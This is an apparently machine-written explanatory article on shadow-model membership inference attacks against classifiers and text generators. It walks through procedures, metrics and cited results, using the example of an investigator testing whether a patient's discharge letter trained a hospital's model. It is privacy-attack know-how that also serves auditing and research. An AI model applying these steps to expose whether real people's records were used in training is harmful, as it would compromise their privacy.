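# Shadow-Model Attacks on Generative Models

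## What a shadow model is and what an attacker can learn from it

A shadow model is a machine-learning model that an attacker trains to imitate another party's model, called the target model. Because the attacker chooses the shadow model's training data, they can compare how it responds to texts it was trained on and texts it wasn't. They then look for the same difference in the target model, whose training data are secret. Researchers mostly use shadow models for membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was part of the target model's training data.

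Suppose a hospital trains a general text generator further on several thousand of its own discharge letters so that it can draft new ones. An insurer's investigator has a copy of one patient's letter, can send prompts to the generator, and wants to know whether that letter was in the training data. The investigator has already read the letter, so they would learn only whether the hospital trained on it. Even that can reveal sensitive information. If the hospital used only letters from patients with HIV, then learning that a letter about a broken wrist was among them reveals that the patient has HIV.

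*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced shadow models, distinguishes membership inference from a more general risk. If a model learns that a symptom is linked to a disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about people with that symptom, including people whose records were not in the training data. No choice of training records prevents this, because the model is meant to find such links. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk to a person from having their own record in the training data.

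### Loss, overfitting and memorisation

A language model takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To generate text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same probabilities also give a score to a text that already exists. For each word of the letter, note the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the letter:

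loss = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

If a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative natural logs are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

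Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this number on the training texts, so those texts tend to have lower losses than comparable texts outside the training set. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, measured this gap in Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records. The average loss was 1.962 on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 2.216 on 10,000 pairs from the held-out evaluation data.

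Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define overfitting as the expected loss on fresh data from the same source minus the expected loss on the training data. They proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but not necessary for it. Their proof that it is not necessary relies on someone tampering with the training algorithm, a rather special case. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, found an example without tampering. Their next-word predictor for Reddit comments picked the right word 18.4% of the time on its training texts and 20.6% of the time on new ones, so by accuracy it had not overfitted. Yet it ranked rare words much higher in contexts that came from its training data. This did not affect accuracy because the model's top guess stayed the same.

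Memorisation is the broader idea, and it must be defined carefully because a model can do well on a text without having stored it. For example, a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may be able to do the arithmetic. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond what it has learned about that kind of text in general. They estimate that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text for one model of that size came to about 7 terabytes. They conclude that most modern language models have too much training data for reliable membership inference on the average record.

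But the hospital's letter may not be an average record. The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, and medical notes are full of them. The hospital also has only a few thousand letters, and may well train on each of them several times. To test the effect of repetition, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained one small model for a single pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it, so that the total amount of training text was equal. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second.

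### What the imitation adds

A low loss on the letter could mean that the generator was trained on it, or that the letter is made of stock phrases that any model of discharge letters would predict well. An investigator who answers "member" whenever the loss is low can therefore be wrong. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this rule on an image classifier trained on half of a standard dataset. Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the rule ranks as the most likely members, only 48% had been in the training data, no better than guessing.

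Shadow models give the investigator something to compare the hospital's generator against. The investigator collects discharge letters from elsewhere, trains several generators on known selections of them, and measures each generator's loss on texts inside and outside its selection. They can then train a small attack classifier to tell the two groups apart, as Shokri and colleagues did. Alternatively, they can include the patient's letter in only some of the selections and check whether the hospital generator's loss on that letter is closer to the losses of the shadow models trained with it or without it. Both methods apply what the investigator learned from the shadow models to the hospital's generator, so their reliability depends on how closely the shadow models resemble it. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, judge that it is easier to achieve good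 performance with shadow models than by attacking the target alone, but that the gain depends heavily on simulating the target accurately, which is hard in practice.

Geneticists had faced the same problem some years earlier. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether one person's DNA was present in a pool from many people, given only how common each genetic variant was in the pool. For each position in the genome, they took the person's own value Y (0, 0.5 or 1), the frequency M in the pool and the frequency Pop in a reference population, and computed |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|. The result is positive when the person's value is closer to the pool frequency than to the reference frequency. A single position provides almost no evidence. For example, if Y is 1, Pop is 0.500 and M is 0.505, the result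 is only 0.005. Over about half a million positions, these small differences add up, and the test could pick out people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Publishing pooled frequencies from a disease study therefore does not hide who took part.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, such tests were called tracing attacks before "membership inference" became the usual term. The reference population serves the same purpose as shadow models do for the hospital's generator, and it has the same weakness, because its ancestry must match the pool's.

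### Shadow models and substitute models

People also build imitations for a different purpose, to copy the target. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual process: write prompts, collect the target's responses, and train a substitute model on the pairs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the word "substitute" for copies of classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Each copy was made with 800 queries and then used to find inputs that the original would misclassify.

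An attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs so that it gives the same answers. The attacker trains a shadow model on independent data, and it matters little whether its answers agree with the target's, as long as it responds to its own training texts the way the target responds to its own. A perfect substitute would reproduce the generator's low loss on the letter exactly, but the investigator still couldn't tell whether that loss meant the generator had trained on the letter. Copying the target first can still help, because the attacker can inspect the copy's parameters.

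The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, uses "substitute" and lists "surrogate" among the alternatives. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses "shadow model" for a copy made with up to a million queries, which is a substitute model by the definition above. Hayes and colleagues call shadow models "reference models". Wu and Cao describe a borderline case, a membership attack whose comparison model learns from text that the target generated. In an unfamiliar paper, the extra model's training data and use are a better guide to its type than its label.

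### The membership inference game

To define success precisely, researchers borrow from cryptography and describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the hospital. The version that Carlini and colleagues use runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side, they pick a record at random from the training set. On the other, they draw a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
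3. The challenger hands over the record without revealing the coin.
4. The attacker may query the model and may draw more records from the population, for instance to train shadow models. They then guess which way the coin fell.
5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

Both kinds of record come from the same population because otherwise the attacker could win without the model, for example by noticing that the members are older letters. Yeom and colleagues also let the fresh draw coincide with a training record. They do this because excluding training records would make very common records more likely to be members, and an attacker could exploit knowing which records are common. In a large and varied population the two versions hardly differ.

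Who picks the record matters more. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a systematisation of such games, that testing random records measures the average person's risk, testing a record fixed in advance measures one individual's risk, and letting the attacker choose the record measures the worst case. The hospital investigator is testing a record fixed in advance, so they can learn little about their patient's risk from a reassuring average.

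Researchers can run many rounds of a membership test in a single training run of a language model. *The mosaic memory of large language models* used 200 artificial texts, each with a 50% chance of going into the training data along with its near-copies.

### What the attacker holds

The game does not specify how much the attacker can see. If the generator's interface returns a probability for each word, as Nemecek and colleagues assumed, the attacker can compute the loss directly. But many services return only text. Song and Shmatikov worked without numerical probabilities, using a ranked list of likely words or, in some tests, a single word.

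Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target's design. The investigator may know its architecture and training procedure, or only which public model the hospital started from. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to know any of this if the target came from a commercial training service, since they can pay the same service to train the shadow models. Most attacks also assume the attacker has records that resemble the target's training data, though these need not include any of the real ones. This is plausible for discharge letters, because researchers can obtain large sets of hospital records with the names removed.

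Papers describe an attacker's access with three labels. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker also sees its parameters. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as knowing the architecture or the public starting model. Definitions vary between papers. Wu and Cao count having the full training set as white-box access, though an attacker who has it has nothing left to infer, and they complain that some work described as black-box is really grey-box.

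### Counting hits and false alarms

An attack usually produces a score, and the attacker flags every record whose score passes some threshold. The results of Nemecek and colleagues, who used the loss alone, convert easily into counts. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flags 10% of non-members, they come out like this:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
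| Members | 1,334 | 8,666 | 10,000 |
| Non-members | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of members that the attack flags (1,334 of 10,000, or 13.3%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags (10%). Yeom and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the attacker's advantage (3.3 percentage points). Precision is the share of flagged records that are members (1,334 of 2,334, or 57%).

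Precision depends on prevalence, the share of members among the records tested, which was 50% by design in this experiment. If only 1 in 100 of the letters tested had been in the training data, the same attack on 20,000 letters would flag about 27 of the 200 members and 1,980 of the 19,800 non-members, and precision would fall to 1.3%. A flag would raise the probability that a letter was a member from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 75. The true-positive and false-positive rates do not change with prevalence, which is why Carlini and colleagues prefer them.

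AUC summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Nemecek and colleagues got 0.539, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, got an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47 against a model that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, even though names and other identifiers had been removed from the summaries. That model was a classifier, not a text generator, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the second shows that removing names does not by itself prevent membership inference. A low AUC can also hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest scores close to 0.5, even though it completely exposes the membership of those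 few people.

### Who runs the procedure

Auditors also use membership inference. According to Carlini and colleagues, it is by far the most common way to audit a model for leaks, and NIST lists two public software libraries for it, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter. An auditor who works for the hospital has an easier job than the investigator because the auditor has the list of training letters and can check every guess.

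Data owners have a better claim than investigators to know what a model was trained on. Song and Shmatikov designed their method for people who want to find out whether a company trained a model on their messages or comments without permission, and they cite the European Union's data-protection law as a reason such checks should exist. They trained shadow models on available data and tested whether a person's writing as a whole, rather than a single text, had been used in training. For a model trained on text from more than 4,000 Reddit users, the AUC stayed close to 0.9. A single query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 on their tasks if the auditor chose it for its rare words. The models they tested were small recurrent networks, an older design, and Hayes and colleagues warn that findings from such networks do not carry over to today's language models.

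## The original shadow-training procedure for classifiers

Shokri and colleagues designed shadow training for classifiers, which sort each record into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier returns a prediction vector, which contains one probability per class, summing to 1. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The attacker knows a record's correct class and can submit the record to read its whole vector.

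One dataset in the original experiments has 197,324 shopper records, each showing which of 600 products the person bought. The researchers clustered the shoppers into as many as 100 shopping styles, and the target model predicted a person's style from their purchases. Suppose an attacker has the record of a shopper with style 37 and wants to know whether a retailer's model was trained on it.

### The five steps

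1. The attacker collects shadow data, meaning records in the same format as the target's training data and with similar content. In the experiment the target trained on 10,000 purchase records and the shadow data came from the rest of the dataset, so the two never overlapped. (Shokri and colleagues also tried synthetic and deliberately corrupted records.)
2. The attacker trains several shadow models, 20 in this case, each on 10,000 records drawn at random from the shadow data. They train them the way the retailer trained the target. If the retailer used a commercial service, the attacker pays for the same service.
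3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own 10,000 training records and with 10,000 records that it did not train on. They label the first group of prediction vectors "in" and the other "out". Twenty shadow models produce 400,000 labelled vectors.
4. The attacker sorts the vectors by the correct class of the record and trains a separate attack classifier for each class, 100 in all, to predict "in" or "out" from the vector. Each one gets about 4,000 vectors on average. Shokri and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and a classifier built by Google's service worked too.
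5. The attacker queries the target once with the shopper's record and passes the resulting vector to the attack classifier for style 37, which returns a probability that the record is a member.

Suppose the retailer's model gives style 37 a probability of 0.95 for this shopper. If the shadow models typically gave style-37 shoppers 0.95 when they had trained on them and 0.6 when they had not, the attack classifier will label this shopper "in". Another style might be so easy to recognise that shadow models give its shoppers 0.95 whether or not they had trained on them, in which case the same probability is no evidence of membership. This is why each class gets its own attack classifier.

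The attack classifier for style 37 does not receive the 600 purchases as input. It applies the same rule to every style-37 vector, whether the shopper is typical of the style or unusual enough that any model would find the record hard to classify. The procedure therefore accounts for differences in difficulty between classes, but not between records of the same class. The shopper's record need not appear anywhere in the shadow data, because the attack classifier learns how models of this kind respond to their training records in general.

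### What the attack achieved

Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had built with two commercial services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. Google's service, retired in 2018, had no settings to adjust. Amazon's let customers choose the number of passes over the training data and the amount of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting. Neither company disclosed what kind of model it built, so the researchers assumed that each service would treat similar data in a similar way.

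On the purchase data with 100 styles, the attack's median precision across classes was 94% against the Google model and 74% against the Amazon model with default settings. The paper's introduction calls these figures accuracy. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would score 50%. Recall was close to 100%, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Against the Google model, the attack had an overall precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.994, which means it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members.

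The attack produces many false alarms if members are rare. Its best result was a precision of 97% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) recalculated this figure in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* and found that precision would have been 78% if only 10% of the tested images had been members.

The researchers used 10 to 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. They used 100 for image classifiers that they trained on their own machines. The table gives their results for models built with Google's service, ordered by number of classes.

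| Dataset | Classes | Shadow models | Target's accuracy on training data | Target's accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records, predicting income) | 2 | 20 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Purchases | 2 | 20 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 50 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Purchases | 10 | 20 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
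| Locations (places people visited in Bangkok) | 30 | 60 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Purchases | 50 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 20 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

On the purchase data, the attack's precision rises from 0.505 with 2 classes to 0.935 with 100. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a longer prediction vector gives the attacker more signals, and that a model separating more classes has to pick up more distinctive details of its training records. But the purchase models also overfitted more as the number of classes grew, with the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data widening from 1.5 to 34 percentage points. The effect of class count therefore cannot be separated from that of overfitting in these results.

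The attack was more precise on the hospital model than on the 20-class purchase model, even though the hospital model had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy (15 points against 22). The hospital model had five times as many classes, which fits the idea that class count matters in its own right, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

The attack did no better than guessing on Adult and barely better on MNIST. The Adult model had hardly overfitted, and its two output probabilities always sum to 1, so the second adds no information. The researchers attribute the MNIST result to the small number of classes and the similarity of the training images within each class.

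### Why it works, and where overfitting falls short as an explanation

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the correct class of each training record. Shokri and colleagues looked for traces of this in two measures: how often the model's answer was right, and how uncertain its vector was. For uncertainty they used normalised entropy:

uncertainty = −(1/log n) × [p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ]

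where n is the number of classes and each p is the probability given to one class. The result is 0 when the model puts everything on one class and 1 when it spreads its probability evenly. With four classes, the vector (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.12 and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.92. Members and non-members differed visibly on both measures wherever the attack succeeded, and the further apart the two groups were, the better it did.

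Overfitting widens this difference. Within a single target model, the classes with larger accuracy gaps were the ones where the attack was more precise, and classes with more training records generally leaked less. Across different kinds of model the relationship breaks down, as the three commercial models trained on the 100-style purchase data show:

| Target model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gap (points) | Median attack precision |
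|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 34.3 | 94% |
| Amazon, up to 10 passes over the data | 94.1% | 46.8% | 47.3 | 74% |
| Amazon, up to 100 passes | 100% | 50.4% | 49.6 | 84% |

Of the two Amazon models, the more overfitted one leaked more. But the Google model leaked the most, although it had the highest test accuracy and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. Shokri and colleagues conclude that a model's type and structure also affect how much it leaks. They couldn't identify which feature was responsible because they had no access to the internals of any of the three models. Part of the explanation may be that the accuracy gap depends only on whether predictions are correct, while the attack classifier uses the entire prediction vector. Two models can make the same number of mistakes and still differ in how much more confident they are on their training records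 than on other records.

Most of the targets in these experiments were poor models by later standards. The image classifiers with the largest training sets got 60% of new images right on CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with 10 categories, and 20% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers that scored about 90% and 60%. It classified membership correctly 59.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple low-loss rule, which uses no shadow models, scored 59.4% and 78.0%. When they set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 1 non-member in 1,000, it identified 0.3% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100. The loss rule identified essentially none, so the shadow models helped, but very little considering that the attack required training 256 of them.

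Replacing the attack classifiers with a simpler method makes little difference. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes comparing the target's correctness, confidence or entropy on a record with a threshold chosen separately for each class. In the same tests by Carlini and colleagues, an attack of this type found 0.1% and 1.4% of members at the strict threshold.

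### One shadow model instead of many

For a classifier with 100 classes of shopping style, the original procedure needs 20 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. In *ML-Leaks* (2019), Salem, Zhang and colleagues cut this to one of each. They split the shadow data in half, trained the shadow model on one half, and queried it with both halves. From each prediction vector they kept only the three highest probabilities, sorted from high to low (or both probabilities, if there were only two classes). They then trained one attack classifier on these lists for all classes.

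The simplified attack performed about as well as the original. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, it reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.95, while the original procedure, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, reached 0.95 and 0.94. Shokri and colleagues had expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate, but on four datasets, going from 1 shadow model to 10 made no significant difference to the simplified attack. This is probably because one shadow model trained on half of the data already supplies enough labelled examples for the attack classifier.

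But the CIFAR-100 comparison was an easy test. The target's accuracy was 78 points higher on its training images than on new ones, and almost any attack works with that much overfitting. On the 100-class purchase data with Google's service, Salem and colleagues report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, compared with 0.935 and 0.994 for Shokri and colleagues. The two groups divided the data differently, so the simplification explains at most part of the drop.

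The simplified attack also ignores the record's correct class. Its input shows that the target gave some class a probability of 0.95, but not whether that class was correct, so the attack can't distinguish a non-member that the target confidently misclassifies from a member. The advantage is that the attack works even when the attacker doesn't know the correct class, which is common. When the attacker doesn't know what type of classifier the target is, a single shadow model may not be enough. Salem and colleagues got poor results with one of the wrong type, and had to train one of each likely type and pool their outputs.

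Average precision and recall also don't show how much the result for one person depends on chance. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated several attacks on the same target with the same shadow data, changing only the random seed. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of members that both runs correctly identified by the number that at least one did. This overlap averaged below 0.4 for the attacks that use shadow models, and it was low on every dataset for Shokri and colleagues' procedure. Adding shadow models raised the overlap slightly in three related attacks, so using only one may make the results slightly less consistent, which a comparison of precision and recall would not detect.

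### The parts that need a fixed list of classes

The first three steps carry over to a text generator, such as the hospital's, without much trouble. The difficulties start with how to use the labelled outputs, because the remaining steps depend in several ways on having a list of classes.

Each record needs one correct class so that the attacker can pick the matching attack classifier, but a discharge letter has no such class. The nearest equivalent is the next word at each position, which turns a vocabulary of 30,000 words into 30,000 classes, most of them too rare to train an attack classifier on. Treating the whole text as the class is infeasible, since that vocabulary allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten words.

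The target and shadow models also have to share the same list of classes. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) left one class out of the shadow data and tested a later attack that compares the target's confidence in a record with the shadow models' confidence in the same record. A shadow model that has never seen a class gives it a probability of about zero, so any confidence from the target looks like a sign of membership. Across 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 images, the attack found on average 1.4% of the missing category's members while wrongly flagging 1% of its non-members.

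The *ML-Leaks* simplification avoids both problems, since three sorted probabilities have the same format whatever the classes are. Its attack classifier worked even when the shadow model had trained on an unrelated dataset. But it still takes one short vector per record, and a generator produces a vector for every word of the letter. An attacker must find a way to turn each letter's several hundred vectors into a single input for the classifier, even though letters differ in length. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare attacks only on classifiers, for a related reason. They consider the whole-sequence scores used in tests on language models, such as perplexity, incompatible with the probabilities that classifiers return for a single record.

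Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, applied the shadow-training procedure to a German-to-English translation system that returned only its translation. They trained ten shadow translators and, instead of using a prediction vector, measured how many words and short phrases each translation shared with a reference translation. They trained five types of attack classifier on these measurements. Accuracy on the target was between 49.9% and 50.4%, and adding the system's own score for its translation did not help. The attack classifiers did little better on sentences translated by the shadow models themselves, so poor imitation of the target did not explain the failure. The measurements contained almost no information about membership, perhaps partly because the target had trained on about 10 million sentence pairs and retained little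 about any one of them.

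## What to measure when the model writes text

The main problem in attacking a text generator is deciding what to measure, since even a better attack classifier could not have made the translation attack work. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the hospital's generator produces 12 million probabilities for a 400-word letter. The attacker has to reduce them to a few numbers that are comparable between letters but still differ between members and non-members. Which numbers the attacker can compute depends on what the service returns.

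### What the attacker can see

If the service returns the probability of every word in a submitted text, the attacker can compute the loss, or a variant that gives some words more weight. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several such scores on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The test set was WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. The ordinary loss gave an AUC of 0.64. Averaging the loss over only the 20% of words with the lowest probabilities gave 0.66, as did comparing the text with slightly altered versions of itself.

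Other services return only a ranked list of likely words, so the attacker can see the true word's rank but not its probability.

Many services return only text. The attacker can still ask for the next word 100 times and count how often the true word comes up, which gives a rough estimate of its probability. The estimate is worst for unlikely words. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 tries.

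*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) measured how much the extra access helps an attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. The attack had an AUC of 0.853 using only the generated text, 0.870 when it could also see how the model splits text into tokens, and 0.937 when it had the probabilities of the generated tokens as well. The test set also compares old Wikipedia texts with new ones, which can inflate all three scores, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

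### Ranks, and decisions about a person

According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), Song and Shmatikov were the first to study membership inference on models that generate text. They assumed the second kind of access, a ranked list without probabilities. Their target models predicted the next word of Reddit comments, translated TED talks from English to French, and wrote replies in film dialogue. Each had trained for 30 epochs on text from 300 people.

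For each task they trained 10 shadow models. For each model they randomly split a pool of 600 other people in half, training on text from 300 and leaving out the other 300. For every word that a person in the pool had written, they gave the shadow model the context and recorded the real word's rank among the 5,000 words in the vocabulary, with rank 1 being the model's best guess. They then grouped the ranks into bands of equal width and counted how many of each person's words fell into each band.

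This histogram has the same length whether a person wrote ten comments or five hundred. If the bands are 100 ranks wide, it is always a list of 50 counts. The ten shadow models together produced 6,000 histograms labelled "member" or "non-member". The attack classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each band, adds up the weighted counts and compares the total with a cut-off. The audit computed the same histogram for a person from the target's ranks and passed it to this classifier.

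The audit correctly classified all 300 members and 300 non-members in each of the three tasks when the target ranked its entire vocabulary and queries were unlimited. It still performed well when the shadow data came from a different domain and when the shadow models had different settings. The table shows how the AUC changed when the target listed only its most likely words. If the true word was not on the list, the researchers counted it in an extra band for misses.

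| Words listed | Reddit comments | Translation | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.785 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.838 | 0.642 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.973 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.981 | 0.714 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.975 |

When the audit saw only the model's 50 or fewer top-ranked words, it got just 55% to 61% of its decisions right on Reddit comments and film dialogue, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply between 50 and 500 words, which suggests that much of the evidence is in the ranks of less likely words. If training moves a word from rank 2,000 to rank 300, the word appears in a list of 500 but not in a list of 50. The translation model leaked much more through short lists, probably because the source sentence already narrows down the possible words. The true word would then usually be near the top whether or not the model had trained on the sentence, so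 even a short list would show small shifts in its rank.

The audit also worked less well when more people had contributed training text. With fewer than 1,000 contributors to the Reddit model, accuracy, precision, recall and AUC were all at least 0.95. With 4,000, precision fell below 0.8, and with 10,000 all the results were clearly worse. Song and Shmatikov expected the method to fail on models trained on text from many tens of thousands of people.

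The auditor does not need much of a person's writing. With 32 queries, every measure was above 0.9 on all three tasks. When the auditor picked the passages with the rarest words, 8 queries gave an almost perfect AUC. Fewer than 8 randomly chosen passages gave poor results.

Disguising the text hurt the attack classifier's decisions more than it weakened the membership signal. The researchers translated the Reddit comments into Japanese and back with Google's service, which garbled many of them. The audit then recognised only 17% of members and got 58% of its decisions right. The AUC was still 0.858, so members tended to score higher than non-members, but the cut-off the classifier had learned from undisguised text was now in the wrong place.

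### Why rare words give the model away

Accuracy did not reveal the leak in the Reddit model, because the model's top guess is nearly always a common word. Song and Shmatikov traced the leak to less common words. The most frequent 20% of the vocabulary made up 86.9% of the words in the Reddit training text and 88.1% of the words in new text, and the model gave these words almost the same probabilities in both. The other 80% of the vocabulary made up only about one word in eight, and the model gave those words higher probabilities in its training text than in new text.

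The average loss includes rare words, but common words dilute their effect. The Reddit model's perplexity was 102 on training text and 113 on new text, a modest difference that gives little idea of how much the predictions for some individual words had changed. The histogram separates common words, which mostly fall into the top bands, from rare words, which mostly fall into the lower ones.

Song and Shmatikov argue that a model can learn general patterns for words that appear in many contexts, but has to memorise the few contexts in which a rare word appears. To test this, they switched off a random share of the model's hidden units and measured its accuracy on its training text. Accuracy fell faster for less frequent words, which is indirect evidence that the model stores them in specific units. In a discharge letter, the most useful words would be the name of an unusual drug or a rare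 diagnosis, while "the patient was admitted with" would reveal almost nothing.

### Why the translation attack did so much worse

Hisamoto and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker had one German sentence with its English translation, could query the translation system once, and had to decide whether the pair was in the training data. They measured the output's overlap with the reference translation in single words and in runs of two, three and four words, and also used BLEU, a standard score that combines these measures.

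In one respect, Hisamoto and colleagues made the task easier than normal: they trained the attacker's ten shadow translators on sentence pairs that the target had also trained on, about 5.5 million in all, although the pairs under test were not among them. The best accuracy was still only 50.4%, which guessing could easily produce with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. Adding a score from a model that estimates translation quality made no difference. The researchers also trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the output and reference together, and its accuracy was 50.0%.

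Some results looked better for reasons other than detecting membership. One classifier correctly rejected 94.1% of sentences from a translation of the Koran, which was not in the training data. The system translated such unfamiliar text badly, so the classifier could detect the unfamiliar subject matter. Another rejected 100% of the sentences because it labeled every input a non-member.

Song and Shmatikov also attacked a translation model, and the two studies differ in at least four ways:

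- **Output.** Song and Shmatikov saw where the true word ranked at each position. Their formulas condition each prediction on the preceding words of the true translation, so one unexpected word does not affect the next. Hisamoto and colleagues saw only the finished translation, which may take a different but equally good route from its second word onwards.
- **Signal.** Overlap with a reference gives a common word as much credit as a rare one. It also rewards a system for translating an easy sentence well, whether or not that sentence was in the training data.
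- **Training data.** Three hundred TED speakers amount to roughly 35,000 sentence pairs, if each gave one talk of average length. The system that Hisamoto and colleagues attacked had trained on about 10 million.
- **Unit of decision.** Song and Shmatikov pooled everything a person had said, while Hisamoto and colleagues judged one sentence.

The studies differ in all four respects at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the effect of pooling. Suppose that members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that each text provides independent evidence. Then the AUC of 0.539 that Nemecek and colleagues got on single health-record questions would rise to about 0.84 for groups of 100. An accuracy of 50.4% on single sentences implies a much smaller difference between members and non-members, and would rise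 only to about 59% for groups of 500. (Hisamoto and colleagues got about 60% on groups of 500, after correcting for the difference in quality between the target and the shadow translators.) Pooling therefore explains only part of the contrast. Song and Shmatikov could get an AUC above 0.8 from a single well-chosen query, so their signal per sentence must also have been much stronger.

### Sampling many continuations

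Later researchers returned to the case where the attacker sees only text. In *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Tang, Lueck et al. (2023) attacked summarisation models by measuring how similar a generated summary was to the reference and how much it changed when they altered the document. The idea is that a model should reproduce a summary it trained on even when the input is slightly different. He et al. tried three versions of this attack on Pythia-6.9B and got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. They did not test the full method, which normally uses shadow models to train its attack classifier, because training shadow models at that scale was unrealistic.

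Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, went back to measuring overlap, but with many samples. They give the model the first half of a text and sample 50 continuations for most datasets and 100 for book passages. They score each continuation against the real second half and keep the highest score. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of words in the real second half that belong to a run of at least a set number of consecutive words also found in the continuation.

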